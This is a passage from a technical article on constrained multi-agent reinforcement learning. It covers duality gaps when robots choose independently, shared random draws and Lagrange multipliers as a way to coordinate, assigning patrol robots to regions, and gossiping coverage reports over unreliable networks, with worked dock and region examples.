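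Their extra input is the accumulated violation itself, $z_t$, in place of a multiplier. At each step the agent earns

$$\tilde r_t = r_0(S_t, A_t) + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1}),$$

where $\Phi$ is a penalty on the violation so far. It is zero while the agent is ahead, grows quadratically for violations up to $\sqrt{T}$, and then continues as a straight line. All the intermediate terms cancel when one adds up the rewards, which leaves the ordinary total minus the penalty on the final violation.

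The slope of $\Phi$ acts like a multiplier. It is the penalty for one more unit of violation, and at first it rises in proportion to the deficit, as $\lambda$ does. But each update to $\lambda$ changes the reward, and therefore the value estimates the agent uses to plan. These changes slowed the earlier methods. With $\Phi$, the reward is a fixed function of the enlarged state, so the agent can plan for how its actions will change the penalty. A fixed reward can therefore handle the constraint, as long as it depends on the deficit as well as the robot's position.

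In a simulation of 32,000 steps, repeated ten times, the algorithm had lower regret and lower violation than the primal-dual method of Yu, Baek and Lee. The algorithm has to know in advance the length of the run, the slack in the constraint, and limits on how much the starting state can affect the totals. Surpluses also count in full against later shortfalls, so an agent that is far ahead may neglect the requirement until its surplus is gone. The floor at zero in the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prevents this.

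The bound also contains the factor $S^2A$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. This factor is small for one robot and a few rooms. For five robots in six regions, even if the state records only each robot's region, $S$ and $A$ are both 7,776 and the factor is about $5 \times 10^{11}$. With every other constant set to 1, the bound on the average shortfall would fall below 1, and so become informative, only after about $2 \times 10^{23}$ steps.

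## What changes when each agent chooses independently

The factor of $5 \times 10^{11}$ comes from treating five robots as one agent whose action is a list of five choices. Bargiacchi (2025) notes that the number of joint policies also grows exponentially with the number of agents, which makes naive methods impractical. A product policy, in which each agent draws its own action independently, avoids most of this growth. The robots can also carry it out without a shared random draw.

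Agents that choose independently cannot correlate their random choices. Without constraints, this does not lower the best reward the team can achieve. A team that maximises one reward and sees the whole state always has a deterministic optimal policy, which is a product policy because it has no randomness to correlate. Even when agents see different things, *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) shows that a shared random signal does not help a "static" team, in which no agent's action affects what another observes. But constrained problems often require randomness, and then it matters whether the agents can correlate their choices.

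### Two robots and two docks

Suppose two robots serve two loading docks, numbered 0 and 1, and lifting a load takes both of them. At every step each robot chooses a dock and reaches it at once. The robots must be together at dock 0 half the time and together at dock 1 the other half. If they choose dock 0 independently, with fixed probabilities $p$ and $q$, the shares of time that they spend together at docks 0 and 1 are

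$$x = pq, \qquad y = (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - (p+q) + pq.$$

Since $p + q \ge 2\sqrt{pq}$, it follows that $y \le (1-\sqrt{x})^2$, or

$$\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y} \le 1.$$

A share of one half for each dock would make the left-hand side 1.41, so no fixed product policy meets the requirements. The most such a policy can give both docks is a quarter of the time each, which happens when both robots toss fair coins and spend half their time apart. But the robots could meet the requirements by going together to dock 0 on even steps and to dock 1 on odd steps.

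### Independence as a quadratic constraint

The general version of this difficulty appears in the occupation measure, the discounted share of time spent on each pair of state and joint action:

$$\nu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P_\pi(S_t = s,\ A_t = a),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Every discounted total is linear in this measure:

$$V_m(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} r_m(s,a)\,\nu_\pi(s,a).$$

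The conditions that make $\nu$ the occupation measure of some joint policy are linear too. Its entries must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the time spent in each state must match the flow into it:

$$\sum_a \nu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\rho(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the starting state. With one agent, these are the only conditions besides the requirements themselves.

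Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what independence adds. For every state $s$, joint action $a$ and agent $n$, a product policy must also satisfy

$$\nu(s,a)\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a') = \Big[\sum_{a'_n}\nu\big(s,(a'_n,a_{-n})\big)\Big]\Big[\sum_{a'_{-n}}\nu\big(s,(a_n,a'_{-n})\big)\Big],$$

where $a_{-n}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents. Dividing both sides by the square of the time spent in $s$ turns this into the ordinary definition of independence: the probability of a joint action equals the probability of agent $n$'s part times the probability of the rest.

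With two docks there is only one state, and the condition reduces to

$$\nu(0,0)\,\nu(1,1) = \nu(0,1)\,\nu(1,0).$$

Always going to dock 0 satisfies the condition, and so does always going to dock 1, because both sides are zero in each case. Halfway between these two measures, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is still zero, so the condition fails. The set of allowed measures is therefore not convex, and the linear-programming argument for a zero duality gap no longer applies.

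Chen and colleagues add that no known polynomial-time algorithm solves optimisation problems with quadratic equality constraints of this kind. Polynomial-time methods exist for one agent with constraints and for a team without them. In their model every agent sees the whole state, so this difficulty is in addition to the one that partial views create.

### The duality gap as the cost of independence

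For any fixed multipliers some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian, so the best product policy does as well as the best joint policy. The upper bound $d(\lambda)$ is therefore the same whether the agents choose jointly or independently. A team that chooses jointly is in effect one agent and has no duality gap, so the lowest bound equals the value of its best feasible policy. This gives the duality gap $\Delta$ for independent agents a simple meaning:

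$$\Delta = V_0(\text{best feasible joint policy}) - V_0(\text{best feasible product policy}).$$

The gap is positive exactly when no optimal joint policy is a product policy. It is zero, for example, if no agent's actions affect another's state and every reward is a sum of individual contributions.

Chen and colleagues prove that the gap can be positive by giving an example with two agents, two actions each and two constraints. In the best product policy, each agent takes action 0 with probability 1/4, and the gap is 3/4.

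The dock problem can be set up to have the same best policy and the same gap. The team earns 1 for every step together at dock 1, and must spend at least 1/16 of the time together at dock 0 and at least 1/4 together at dock 1. Robots that choose jointly can spend 1/16 of the time at dock 0 and 15/16 at dock 1. For independent robots, the square-root inequality limits the share at dock 1 to $(1 - 1/4)^2 = 9/16$, which they reach with $p = q = 1/4$. They spend the remaining 6/16 of the time apart, so the team loses 3/8 per step. With a discount factor of 1/2, the discounted total is twice the reward per step, so the gap is 3/4.

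### Effects on learning algorithms

In this dock problem, the product policy that maximises the Lagrangian sends both robots to the same dock whatever the multipliers, leaving the other dock unserved. Both robots go to dock 0 if $\lambda_0 > 1 + \lambda_1$ and to dock 1 if $\lambda_0 < 1 + \lambda_1$. At equality, either dock is optimal. Chen and colleagues prove the same result for their own example, where every policy that the primal-dual method produces is infeasible, even with exact optimisation.

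Their general theorem covers a method that runs for $T$ iterations and then draws one of its $T$ policies at random. The expected loss in the objective, compared with the best product policy, falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The bound on the weighted sum of the constraint shortfalls falls at the same rate, but only down to $2\Delta$.

Chen and colleagues state the second bound for each policy's shortfall separately, so a surplus in one policy cannot offset a deficit in another. In that form, the bound fails even for one agent. Suppose an agent must take each of two actions at least 45 per cent of the time. The gap is zero, but the method can switch forever between a policy that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second. Each policy then misses one requirement by 45 percentage points. The standard argument does support the bound for the average over all the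 policies, though $2\Delta$ is only an upper limit. In the dock problem, the method's policies meet both requirements on average, despite the gap of 3/4.

Chen and colleagues also propose a "primal" algorithm that uses no multipliers. It checks the requirements in random order. If one falls short by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm improves the policy for that requirement alone. Otherwise, it improves the objective. In each update, agent $n$ multiplies the probability of each of its actions by $\exp(\alpha_{\text{step}} Q_n)$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here $\alpha_{\text{step}}$ is a step size, and $Q_n$ estimates the total that follows if the agent takes that action and the others follow their current policies.

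The error bound for this algorithm contains an "advantage gap" instead of the duality gap. An action's advantage is its gain over the current policy's average, and the advantage gap is the largest difference between a joint action's advantage and the sum of the advantages of its individual parts. The gap is small when the effects of the agents' actions are nearly additive. If both robots always choose dock 1, then under the requirement for dock 0, neither gains anything by moving there alone, but they gain 1 by moving together, so the advantage gap is at least 1.

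Neither algorithm is always better. In the example with the gap of 3/4, the primal algorithm gets close to the best product policy from a suitable starting point. With a step size of 0.001, the theorem guarantees that after about 51,000 iterations the policy is feasible and both probabilities stay within 0.014 of 1/4. In a second example, the primal-dual algorithm finds the optimum in one iteration, while the primal algorithm never becomes feasible if the agents start with $p + q = 1$.

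Robots that earn a reward for being at the same dock, whichever one it is, can fall into a similar trap. If robot 1 favours dock 0 exactly as much as robot 2 favours dock 1, each adjusts towards the other by the same amount. Both end up choosing each dock with probability 1/2, so they meet half the time, although they could always meet if they agreed on a dock. This is also a common starting policy. A small random error would let the robots escape in this case, so the trap matters more for exact updates than for noisy ones.

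### Taking turns with a shared multiplier

The even-and-odd schedule works because the robots share a clock. A shared multiplier can also coordinate them, and it adjusts the schedule to the requirements. For example, in the original task, which requires half the time at each dock, the multipliers can follow the update rule of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, with $\eta = 0.5$ and rollouts of ten steps. Both robots go to the dock with the larger multiplier, or to dock 0 if the multipliers are equal.

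The multipliers $(\lambda_0, \lambda_1)$ start at zero, and the first rollout, at dock 0, changes them to (0, 0.25). The second, at dock 1, changes them to (0.25, 0). The third, at dock 0, returns them to (0, 0.25), and the robots alternate between the docks from then on. The robots follow a product policy for every value of the multipliers, but by alternating they meet a requirement that no fixed product policy can meet.

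Independent choice also works in the version with a reward at dock 1. Each rollout at dock 1 raises $\lambda_0$ by 0.031. Once $\lambda_0$ passes 1, the robots spend one rollout at dock 0, which lowers it by 0.469, fifteen times as much. They spend one rollout in sixteen at dock 0, so they earn 15/16 per step on average, the same as robots that choose jointly.

This suggests a general result, inferred by combining the two papers and not proved in either. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' argument depends on the available policies only through $d(\lambda)$, which is the same for product policies as for joint ones when every agent sees the whole state. So if a team's product policy maximises the Lagrangian for every $\lambda$, and the theorem's other assumptions hold, the team should meet its long-run average constraints almost surely and come within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best joint policy. The slack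 that the theorem requires can even come from a joint policy that the agents could never follow independently. The duality gap would then measure the loss from keeping one product policy, and a team can avoid that loss by changing policies together.

Remarks by Khan and Subramanian (2023) in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (partially observable Markov decision processes) support this reading. They point out that all agents can reproduce an instruction that depends deterministically on their common history. The same applies to multipliers if every agent knows how well the team has met each requirement. Fixed multipliers may produce an infeasible policy, but Khan and Subramanian expect this to matter less during learning, when the multipliers keep changing.

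The agents must use the same multipliers, and even a short delay in sharing them can remove the benefit. If robot 2 uses multipliers that are one rollout old, the two robots meet only in every second rollout. They are then together at each dock a quarter of the time, no more than if each chose a dock by tossing a fair coin, and both multipliers grow without limit. The robots must also break ties in the same way, because they may go to different docks if each tosses its own coin when the multipliers are equal or nearly equal.

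Training must also find the best joint choice for each $\lambda$, not merely one that no agent can improve alone. Two robots at dock 1 may both stay there after $\lambda_0$ becomes the larger multiplier, because neither gains by leaving without the other. Training with access to the whole team's information can help avoid this but does not guarantee it.

### Strong duality when agents share a random draw

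*A Strong Duality Result for Cooperative Decentralized Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, December 2023) proves that the constrained problem has no duality gap when cooperative agents have partial and differing observations, which may seem to contradict the discussion above. The theorem covers discounted costs, countably many observations and finitely many actions, with constraint costs bounded on both sides and an objective cost bounded from below.

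The two results concern different classes of policies, because Khan and Subramanian let the agents share a random draw and Chen and colleagues do not. In Khan and Subramanian's model, the team first makes one random draw that selects a local policy for each agent. Each agent then follows its own policy and randomises independently of the others. The possible probability distributions for the first draw form a convex set, and the expected costs are linear in those probabilities, so a minimax theorem gives strong duality.

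*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* and *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) are earlier versions of the work that claimed strong duality without common randomness. In their proofs, each agent privately draws a policy before the start. But the minimax theorem needs a convex set, and averaging two distributions of independent draws generally gives a distribution of correlated draws, which private randomness cannot produce.

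The docks provide a counterexample if the discount factor is 0.1. The first step then carries 90 per cent of the weight, so taking turns helps little. Independent robots can give the worse-served dock at most 32.5 per cent of the discounted time, even if their policies change from step to step. With a shared coin flip, the robots can give each dock 50 per cent in expectation. If each dock must receive 40 per cent, independent robots have no feasible policy, although the Lagrangian bound is finite.

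The conference version replaced the private draws with a joint one. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025) now states that strong duality may fail when agents randomise independently, and cites the example of Chen and colleagues. It also proves that agents who each draw a whole policy privately before the start achieve no more than agents who randomise privately at each step. With finitely many observations, one joint draw at the start achieves the same occupation measures as a coordinator who knows only the common information and sends random instructions at every step.

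That equivalence concerns expectations. Within a single run, the timing of the shared draw matters, as the original dock task shows:

| How the robots choose | What they share | Expected time together at docks 0 and 1 | Time in a single long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fair coins at every step | Nothing | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| One joint coin toss before the start | One random bit | 1/2, 1/2 | All at one dock |
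| A joint coin toss at every step | A random bit per step | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| The dock with the larger multiplier | The multipliers | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The single coin toss before the start has the same fault as the robot that tosses a coin and then parks in one region forever. Strong duality for such mixtures therefore does not guarantee that trajectories satisfy the constraints almost surely. Changing the multipliers over time can guarantee this without shared randomness.

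But they cannot make up for missing observations. Suppose a load appears at a random dock at each step, and only robot 1 sees where. Robot 2 can only guess, so the team lifts at most half the loads, while a team that saw everything could lift them all. If the requirement is 60 per cent, its multiplier grows forever and the robots still miss it. With partial views, $d(\lambda)$ has to be the maximum over policies that the agents can follow using their own observations. Turn-taking could then be expected to match at most the best joint draw over such policies, not the best policy of a team that sees the whole state.

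## Assigning agents when there are more regions than agents

In the loading task, robot 2 had to guess because it could not see where the load was. Each patrol robot knows only its own position, but the multipliers give the robots enough information to divide up the regions.

Agorio and colleagues study $N$ agents and $M$ regions, with $M > N$. If $S_t^n$ is the position of agent $n$ and $\mathcal{S}_m$ is region $m$, the team's reward for that region is

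$$r_m(S_t) = \max_{n=1,\dots,N} \mathbb{1}[S_t^n \in \mathcal{S}_m].$$

A second agent in the same region therefore adds nothing. As before, the long-run average of $r_m$ must reach $c_m$ for every region.

### Why identical robots flock together

If the team earned 1 for every robot in a region, each robot could learn alone, but five robots in one room would count as five visits. With the "at least one" reward, the value of a visit depends on where the teammates are. Suppose each robot picks one region per rollout and travel takes no time. By going to region $m$, a robot adds

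$$\lambda_m \times P(\text{no teammate is in region } m)$$

to the team's expected weighted reward per step. For example, Agorio and colleagues examined a trained pair of robots at $\lambda = (5, 2.5, 0, 5)$ in their 2024 paper. If one robot goes to region 1 with probability 0.8 and to region 4 otherwise, the other adds 1 by going to region 1, 2.5 by going to region 2 and 4 by going to region 4. The trained robots did head for different regions, 1 and 4.

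A robot trained alone does not account for teammates, so it heads for the region with the largest multiplier. Copies of it do the same, so the whole team covers one region at a time. Such a team cannot meet required shares that add up to more than 1, and those in the five-robot patrol add up to 2.1.

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, calculated how much coverage a team loses when all its agents choose the same region. With $N$ agents and $M$ equally weighted regions, such a team covers $1/M$ of the regions, while a team that spreads out covers $\min\{M,N\}/M$. The difference is $(\min\{M,N\}-1)/M$, or two thirds for five robots and six regions. Amir et al. also trained four agents on four tasks, and the difference matched the predicted three quarters.

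*Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (Collet and Korman, 2018) describes the same flocking in a model of foraging. If every visitor to a site receives the site's full value, they all choose the best site. If a visitor receives the value only when alone there, the equilibrium gives the best coverage that identical strategies can achieve. Under this second rule, a visitor's expected payoff has the same form as the expression above, so a shared team reward gives each robot the same incentive to spread out.

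Identical robots can also spread out by choosing regions at random. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that agents with shared parameters can do exponentially worse as their number grows. That would happen here if the robots had to cover $N$ regions at the same time. Five robots that choose independently and evenly among five regions cover all five only 3.8 per cent of the time.

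Long-run shares are much easier to meet, because each region still has a robot in it 67 per cent of the time. The five-robot patrol could meet its thresholds if each robot spent about 2, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 17 per cent of its time in the six regions, independently of the others. The last region, for instance, would have at least one robot in it for a fraction $1 - (1-0.167)^5 = 0.6$ of the time. These shares add up to 53 per cent, which leaves nearly half of each robot's time for travel. The robots therefore must not flock, but the thresholds are low enough that they would not have to coordinate.

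Higher thresholds require coordination. With two robots and three equal regions, independent identical robots can cover each region at most 56 per cent (5/9) of the time, while coordinated robots can reach 67 per cent.

### Training one robot at a time

The training algorithm repeats the following steps in a simulator:

1. Draw a vector of multipliers $\lambda$ at random, give it to all agents and keep it fixed for the episode.
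2. Draw starting positions and let every agent act on its own position and $\lambda$ for $T_0$ steps.
3. At each step, compute the weighted team reward $\sum_m \lambda_m (r_m - c_m)$ from all the agents' positions.
4. Estimate the gradient of the Lagrangian and adjust the parameters of each learning agent's policy.

If agent $n$'s policy $\pi_n$ has parameters $\theta^n$, its part of the gradient is

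$$\nabla_{\theta^n}\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^n(S^n,A^n,\lambda)\;\nabla_{\theta^n}\log \pi_n(A^n \mid S^n,\lambda)\big].$$

Here $Q^n$ is the future team reward, relative to its long-run average, when agent $n$ takes a given action in a given position. It is averaged over the teammates' positions and actions.

The formula holds because the policy is a product, so its logarithm is a sum in which only agent $n$'s term depends on $\theta^n$. That term involves only agent $n$'s position and action, so averaging the team's value over the other agents does not change the expectation. An agent can therefore improve its policy without observing its teammates, as long as it receives the team reward.

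In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2014) proved that when agents choose independently, their separate gradient steps add up to the step a central learner would take. They also noted that these steps lead only to a local optimum.

Larger simultaneous changes can make the team perform worse. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two agents and two actions. The team's reward is 2 if the agents choose different actions, 0 if both choose action 0 and −1 if both choose action 1. If each agent chooses action 0 more than 60 per cent of the time, the best response for either is to switch to action 1. If both switch at once, the team gets −1, the worst outcome. Similarly, two patrol robots that both favour one of two equally weighted regions can both switch to the other.

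For the five-robot patrol, Agorio and colleagues avoid this by training one robot at a time. They first train one robot alone and copy its parameters to all five. One robot then resumes training while the others act with fixed policies. Once its policy settles, the next robot resumes training.

In an idealised version without travel, all five copies start by choosing the region with the largest multiplier. The first robot to retrain gains most by switching to the region with the second-largest multiplier, because its four teammates already cover the first. The next robot to retrain switches to the third. After four robots have retrained, the team covers the top five regions.

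Zhong and colleagues prove that a related sequential update scheme never lowers the team's return and converges to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the result by changing its policy alone. But *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example of such an equilibrium that is not the best for the team. In the idealised assignment problem, every such equilibrium is best for the team, because a single robot can improve the total by moving whenever two robots share a region or an empty region has a larger multiplier than an occupied one.

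When travel takes time, robots can get stuck in a poor joint plan. Suppose two regions with weight 1 lie 40 steps apart, and a robot starts in each. If the robots swap places at the start of a 100-step rollout, each region has a robot for the last 60 steps and the team earns 120. If only one robot stays, the other still leaves its own region empty, and the team earns 100. Neither robot can therefore improve on the swap by changing its plan alone, although the team would earn 200 if both stayed.

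The designer must also decide which multipliers to draw. In *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*, Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026) trained a controller that saves energy by switching off cells in a mobile network, with a limit on how many users get poor service. The controller saved more energy when they drew service targets evenly and converted them into multipliers than when they drew multipliers from a wide fixed range.

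In the assignment problem, only the ratios between multipliers matter, because doubling all of them doubles every reward without changing the best policy. But the ratios that occur in deployment may be rare in training. In the worked example below, one multiplier is positive and the other two are exactly zero for almost the whole run, and drawing multipliers from a continuous range would almost never produce that combination.

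All of this happens offline and does not enforce the constraints. Under a fixed $\lambda$, the ideal team leaves $M - N$ regions permanently empty. The thresholds affect the robots' behaviour only in deployment, when the multipliers start to change.

### Covering the regions with the largest multipliers

For the changing multipliers to work, a team that maximises the weighted reward must, on average, push large multipliers down. Agorio and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 1. Let $V$ be the vector of long-run averages under a policy that maximises the Lagrangian for $\lambda$. If every $c_m$ is below 1, the thresholds add up to at most $N-1$, and an agent can always stay in a region, then

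$$\lambda \cdot (V - c) \ \ge\ (1 - \max_m c_m)\,\max_m \lambda_m.$$

To prove it, number the regions so that $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_M$. If the regions do not overlap, $N$ agents can cover at most $N$ of them at once, so the best policy stations one agent in each of the first $N$. The journeys there do not affect a long-run average. Thus $V_m = 1$ for the first $N$ regions and 0 for the rest, and

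$$\lambda\cdot(V-c) = (1-c_1)\lambda_1 + \sum_{m=2}^{N}(1-c_m)\lambda_m - \sum_{m>N} c_m\lambda_m.$$

The first term is at least $(1-\max_m c_m)\lambda_1$, which is positive if $\lambda_1$ is, because every threshold is below 1. In the first sum every multiplier is at least $\lambda_N$, and in the second every multiplier is at most $\lambda_N$. Together the two sums are therefore at least

$$\lambda_N\Big[(N-1) - \sum_{m=2}^{M} c_m\Big].$$

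The bracket cannot be negative if the thresholds add up to at most $N-1$. Dropping it leaves the lemma.

Under this policy, each agent can work out its region from the multipliers alone. Agent 1 takes the region with the largest multiplier, agent 2 takes the region with the second largest, and so on. Knowing the other agents' positions would not improve the long-run average. The lemma holds however ties are broken, because all policies that maximise the Lagrangian have the same $\lambda \cdot V$.

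The limit of $N-1$ is stricter than necessary. Without travel time, it restricts the lemma to tasks that the team could do with one robot fewer. The thresholds can total at most $N$, since the team covers at most $N$ regions at a time. Without travel time, any total up to $N$ is achievable if no threshold exceeds 1. For example, two robots can cover each of three regions 65 per cent of the time, a total of 1.95. In every 100 steps, robot A spends 65 in region 1 and then 35 in region 2, while robot B spends 30 in region 2, then 65 in region 3, and is idle for 5.

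A small change to the proof closes most of the difference, though neither paper by Agorio and colleagues includes it. Keeping $c_1$ in the count gives

$$\lambda\cdot(V-c) \ \ge\ \min\Big\{1-\max_m c_m,\ N-\sum_m c_m\Big\}\,\max_m\lambda_m.$$

This bound is positive whenever each threshold is below 1 and their sum is less than $N$. It equals the original bound when the sum is at most $N-1$, and it shrinks to zero as the sum approaches $N$.

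The 2024 experiments fall between the two limits. In one, two robots had to cover each of four regions 30 per cent of the time. In another, two robots had thresholds of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for three regions. The thresholds in each experiment add up to 1.2, above $N-1 = 1$, and the robots met all of them. The original lemma does not apply to these cases, but the modified bound does, and it gives the same factors of 0.7 and 0.5 that the original formula would.

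### Two robots and three regions

Suppose robots A and B must cover each of three regions 30 per cent of the time. They communicate perfectly, travel takes no time and $\eta = 0.5$. A region's multiplier changes by $0.5 \times (0.3 - 1) = -0.35$ after a full rollout with a robot there, and by $+0.15$ after a rollout without one. The robots cover the two regions with the largest multipliers. They break ties in the cyclic order 1, 2, 3, 1, starting from the region with the largest multiplier, or from region 1 if all three are equal.

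| Rollout | $\lambda$ at the start | Robot A | Robot B | $\lambda$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | Region 1 | Region 2 | (0, 0, 0.15) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 0.15) | Region 1 | Region 3 | (0, 0.15, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0.15, 0) | Region 2 | Region 3 | (0.15, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (0.15, 0, 0) | Region 2 | Region 1 | (0, 0, 0.15) |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0.15) | Region 3 | Region 1 | (0, 0.15, 0) |
| 6 | (0, 0.15, 0) | Region 3 | Region 2 | (0.15, 0, 0) |
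| 7 | (0.15, 0, 0) | Region 1 | Region 2 | (0, 0, 0.15) |

From rollout 2 on, the multipliers repeat every three rollouts, and the robots return to their original places after six. Each region has a robot in two rollouts out of three, well above the required 30 per cent. From rollout 2 on, $\lambda\cdot(V-c)$ is $0.15 \times 0.7 = 0.105$, so the lemma holds with equality.

Only one robot moves at a time, and both follow the same rule. A robot stays if its region is one of the two to cover, and otherwise goes to the region with the positive multiplier. This works because the robots start in different places. If they started together, they would never separate. Similarly, in simulations by Amir and colleagues, agents with identical networks learned to act differently once they could sense one another.

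If ties instead always go to the lower-numbered region, one robot stays in region 1 permanently and the other alternates between regions 2 and 3. The shares are then 100, 50 and 50 per cent, which also meets the constraints. The method guarantees each region its minimum but not an even split of the surplus.

Now suppose each trip takes $d$ steps. In every three rollouts, each region has a robot for one full rollout and for another that is $d$ steps short, so its share is

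$$\frac{2T_0 - d}{3T_0} = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{d}{3T_0}.$$

With $T_0 = 100$ and $d = 10$, each share falls from 67 to 63 per cent. The cycle stays the same for trips of up to 40 steps, and at 40 steps each share is still 53 per cent. This rotation can meet the thresholds $c_m$ only if $d/T_0$ is at most $N - \sum_m c_m$. If the thresholds were 0.65 each, that limit would be 0.05, so a rollout would have to last at least 20 times as long as a trip.

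Engineers who schedule data traffic face a similar trade-off. A region's deficit behaves like a queue that grows by $c_m$ per step and shrinks by 1 for each step a robot is there. Covering the regions with the largest multipliers corresponds to the MaxWeight rule, which serves the combination of queues with the largest total backlog. If switching between queues takes no time, MaxWeight keeps the backlogs stable whenever any rule can. *Heavy Traffic Queue Length Behavior in Switches with Reconfiguration Delay* (2017) notes that MaxWeight loses this property once switching takes time, because it ignores the time lost by switching too often.

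Wang and Javidi (2015), in *Adaptive Policies for Scheduling with Reconfiguration Delay*, restored the property by switching only when the gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises more slowly than the backlog, so switches become rarer under heavy load. The rule can be used without knowing the load or the delay in advance. Methods that switch at fixed intervals need this information to choose the interval, as does a patrol team with a fixed $T_0$. Their proof covers optical networks with a fixed delay, but not robots whose travel times depend on where they are.

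Training over finite rollouts biases the robots somewhat toward staying where they are. At the start of a rollout, leaving region $a$ for an empty region $b$ is worthwhile only if $\lambda_b (T_0 - d) > \lambda_a T_0$. With $T_0 = 100$ and $d = 10$, $\lambda_b$ must be at least 11 per cent larger than $\lambda_a$. This effect is absent from Lemma 1, which assumes an infinite horizon, over which a single trip makes no difference.

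### When a robot cannot stay in a region

The lemma assumes that an agent can remain in any region indefinitely. A robot that has to recharge or an aircraft that has to keep circling cannot do this. Agorio and colleagues say that an agent only needs to stay for a large enough fraction of the time.

Repeating the proof gives a value for that fraction. If an agent can cover its region only a share $f$ of the time, and $f$ is at least as large as every threshold, the factor in the modified bound becomes the smaller of $f - \max_m c_m$ and $fN - \sum_m c_m$. In the five-robot patrol, where the largest threshold is 0.6, robots that spend a quarter of their time charging elsewhere would have $f = 0.75$, and the factor would fall from 0.4 to 0.15.

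With $f = 0.5$ this argument fails, even though five robots could still supply 2.5 regions' worth of attention and the thresholds require only 2.1. A second robot would have to take over in the most demanding region while the first charged, but robots that see only their own positions and the multipliers cannot tell during a rollout that a teammate has left.

The 2025 assumption also requires only that agents can stay in a region, but the proof needs them to be able to reach every region too. Suppose three rooms have doors that lock behind any robot that enters. Two robots can stay in their rooms forever, as the assumption requires, but neither can reach the third room, however large its multiplier becomes.

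## Agreeing on multipliers over an unreliable network

The robots can use the multipliers to divide up the regions only if every robot knows them. To update a multiplier, a robot has to know how often at least one robot was in that region, but it can observe only its own visits. Agorio and colleagues therefore have the robots gossip, meaning that each robot sends what it knows to the teammates it can reach, and they pass it on in turn.

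### Reports that combine by taking the maximum

For every region $m$ and step $\tau$, robot $n$ stores one bit, $R^n_{m,\tau}(t)$. The bit is 1 if the robot knows by time $t$ that some robot was in the region at step $\tau$. At first the robot knows only about itself, so the bit starts at 1 if it was in the region and at 0 if it was not. At each later step the robot applies

$$R^n_{m,\tau}(t) = \max_{n' \in \mathcal{N}_n(t) \cup \{n\}} R^{n'}_{m,\tau}(t-1),$$

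where $\mathcal{N}_n(t)$ is the set of robots in contact with robot $n$ at time $t$.

Suppose five robots, A to E, stand in a line and each can communicate only with its immediate neighbours. If A is in region 3 at step 100, B learns this at step 101, C at 102, D at 103 and E at 104. If D was also in region 3 at step 100, E already knows at step 101 that the region was occupied, and the later news about A changes nothing.

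The maximum suits this task because a second robot in a region adds nothing to the team's reward. A sum would count the same visit twice if a robot received the report of it by two routes. The bit does not show which robot was in the region or where the others are. With six regions and rollouts of 100 steps, a robot stores 600 bits per rollout.

The bits can be wrong only when a missing report makes a region look emptier than it was. Multipliers rise when coverage looks low, so a robot's copy of a multiplier is never below the value it would compute with full information.

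### A fixed network

In the 2024 version, the network is fixed and connected. Its diameter $d$ is the number of links between the two robots that are furthest apart, which is 4 for five robots in a line. Every report reaches everyone within $d$ steps, so at the end of a rollout a robot can lack reports only about the last $d$ steps. Each missing step changes a multiplier by $\eta/T_0$, which gives

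$$0 \ \le\ \lambda^n_{m,k} - \lambda_{m,k} \ \le\ \frac{\eta d}{T_0}.$$

Let $\lambda^n_{m,k}$ be robot $n$'s copy of the multiplier and $\lambda_{m,k}$ its value with full information. With $\eta = 0.5$, $T_0 = 100$ and $d = 4$, the two differ by at most 0.02, while the multiplier of a region with threshold 0.6 grows by 0.3 if the region stays empty for a whole rollout.

These errors do not accumulate, because each robot corrects them. It acts on a provisional multiplier during the next rollout. By the end of that rollout, the late reports have arrived, and the robot uses them to recalculate the old multiplier before computing the new one.

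The 2024 theorem guarantees that every region's time average reaches its full threshold $c_m$ with probability one. Like Lemma 1, it requires thresholds below 1 that add up to at most $N-1$. The training errors, the step size and $\eta d/T_0$ must also be small compared with $(1-c_{\max})/\sqrt{M}$, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest threshold.

Mobile robots rarely have a fixed network. In the 2024 simulation with two robots and four regions, the robots were within their 2.5-metre communication range only 30 per cent of the time. The theorem did not cover this case, but the robots still satisfied their requirements over 200,000 steps. Their copies of the multipliers differed until they met and exchanged reports. At one meeting, a robot received a report that its teammate had just taken the middle region, so it continued to the region on the right.

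### Links that work with probability $p$

The 2025 model assumes a connected network in which each link works with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the other links and of earlier steps. A report takes $1/p$ steps on average to cross one link. No robot is more than $d$ links from the sender, so a report reaches any given robot within $d/p$ steps on average.

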